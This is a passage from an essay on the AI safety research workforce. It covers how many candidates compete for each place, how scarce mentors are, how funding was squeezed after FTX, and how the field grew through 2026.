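The founder guessed that the field had between two and 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covered people who could make a useful contribution within a month, and the higher one included those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. The founder based these guesses on hiring and on talking to other employers, without a firm method, and admitted to being biased in favour of new organisations. Even so, the lower estimate contrasts sharply with FHI's experience in 2015, when the institute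 was prepared to hire people with no knowledge of AI safety.

The supply of AI safety researchers had grown partly because new programmes, such as MATS and ARENA, trained people outside universities. These programmes had also become competitive, and rejected people whom Apollo's founder thought capable of contributing. Even graduates could struggle to find full-time jobs.

One limit on places was the number of experienced people who could guide newcomers. If each could look after four, an organisation with five of them would have room for only 20 newcomers, however much money it had. Many of the most experienced researchers worked at the large AI companies and had little reason to leave, since they had high salaries and plenty of computing power there. The moves that had taken a fellow from FHI in 2016 were now also limiting how many beginners the rest of the field could take. The founder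 thought employers were too cautious about this, and that many fairly junior researchers could already be good mentors.

Funding had also become a problem again. The founder believed that AI safety was underfunded, and suspected that the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was one reason. The essay proposed funding new groups of up to five people for a year, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person. A group of five at the highest rate would have cost $1.5 million, as much as FLI had awarded to SAIRC for three years.

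Donors were also short of staff. In *New roles on my team*, the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking wrote in October 2023 that all the organization's teams working on catastrophic risks were "heavily capacity constrained". A group might therefore have failed to get a grant because nobody was available to assess it, rather than because donors were unwilling to fund it.

Funding has since grown greatly, and the staff estimates given earlier imply that the field added about 700 full-time equivalents between 2022 and 2025. That is around 230 a year, ten times the number of posts that FHI, CSER and CFI advertised or promised in 2015, though part of the increase comes from counting more organisations. The founder's guess of two to 20 candidates for every place predates most of this growth, and there is no equally direct estimate for 2026.

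Beginners still report difficulty entering the field, however. In online discussions, they and the people who advise them complain that careers guidance makes the jobs seem easier to get than they are. Some also point out that months of unpaid study and applications are a serious risk for anyone without savings.

Advertisements give a rough idea of what is available. The entry-level openings in one 2026 listing of AI safety jobs included a junior policy post, but also a place on a London training programme. The Center for AI Safety wanted at least ten years' experience for a senior communications post.

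University places are also easier to find than they were when Muehlhauser wrote. *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*, a guide for researchers who want to enter the field, links to a database of professors that readers can filter for open positions.
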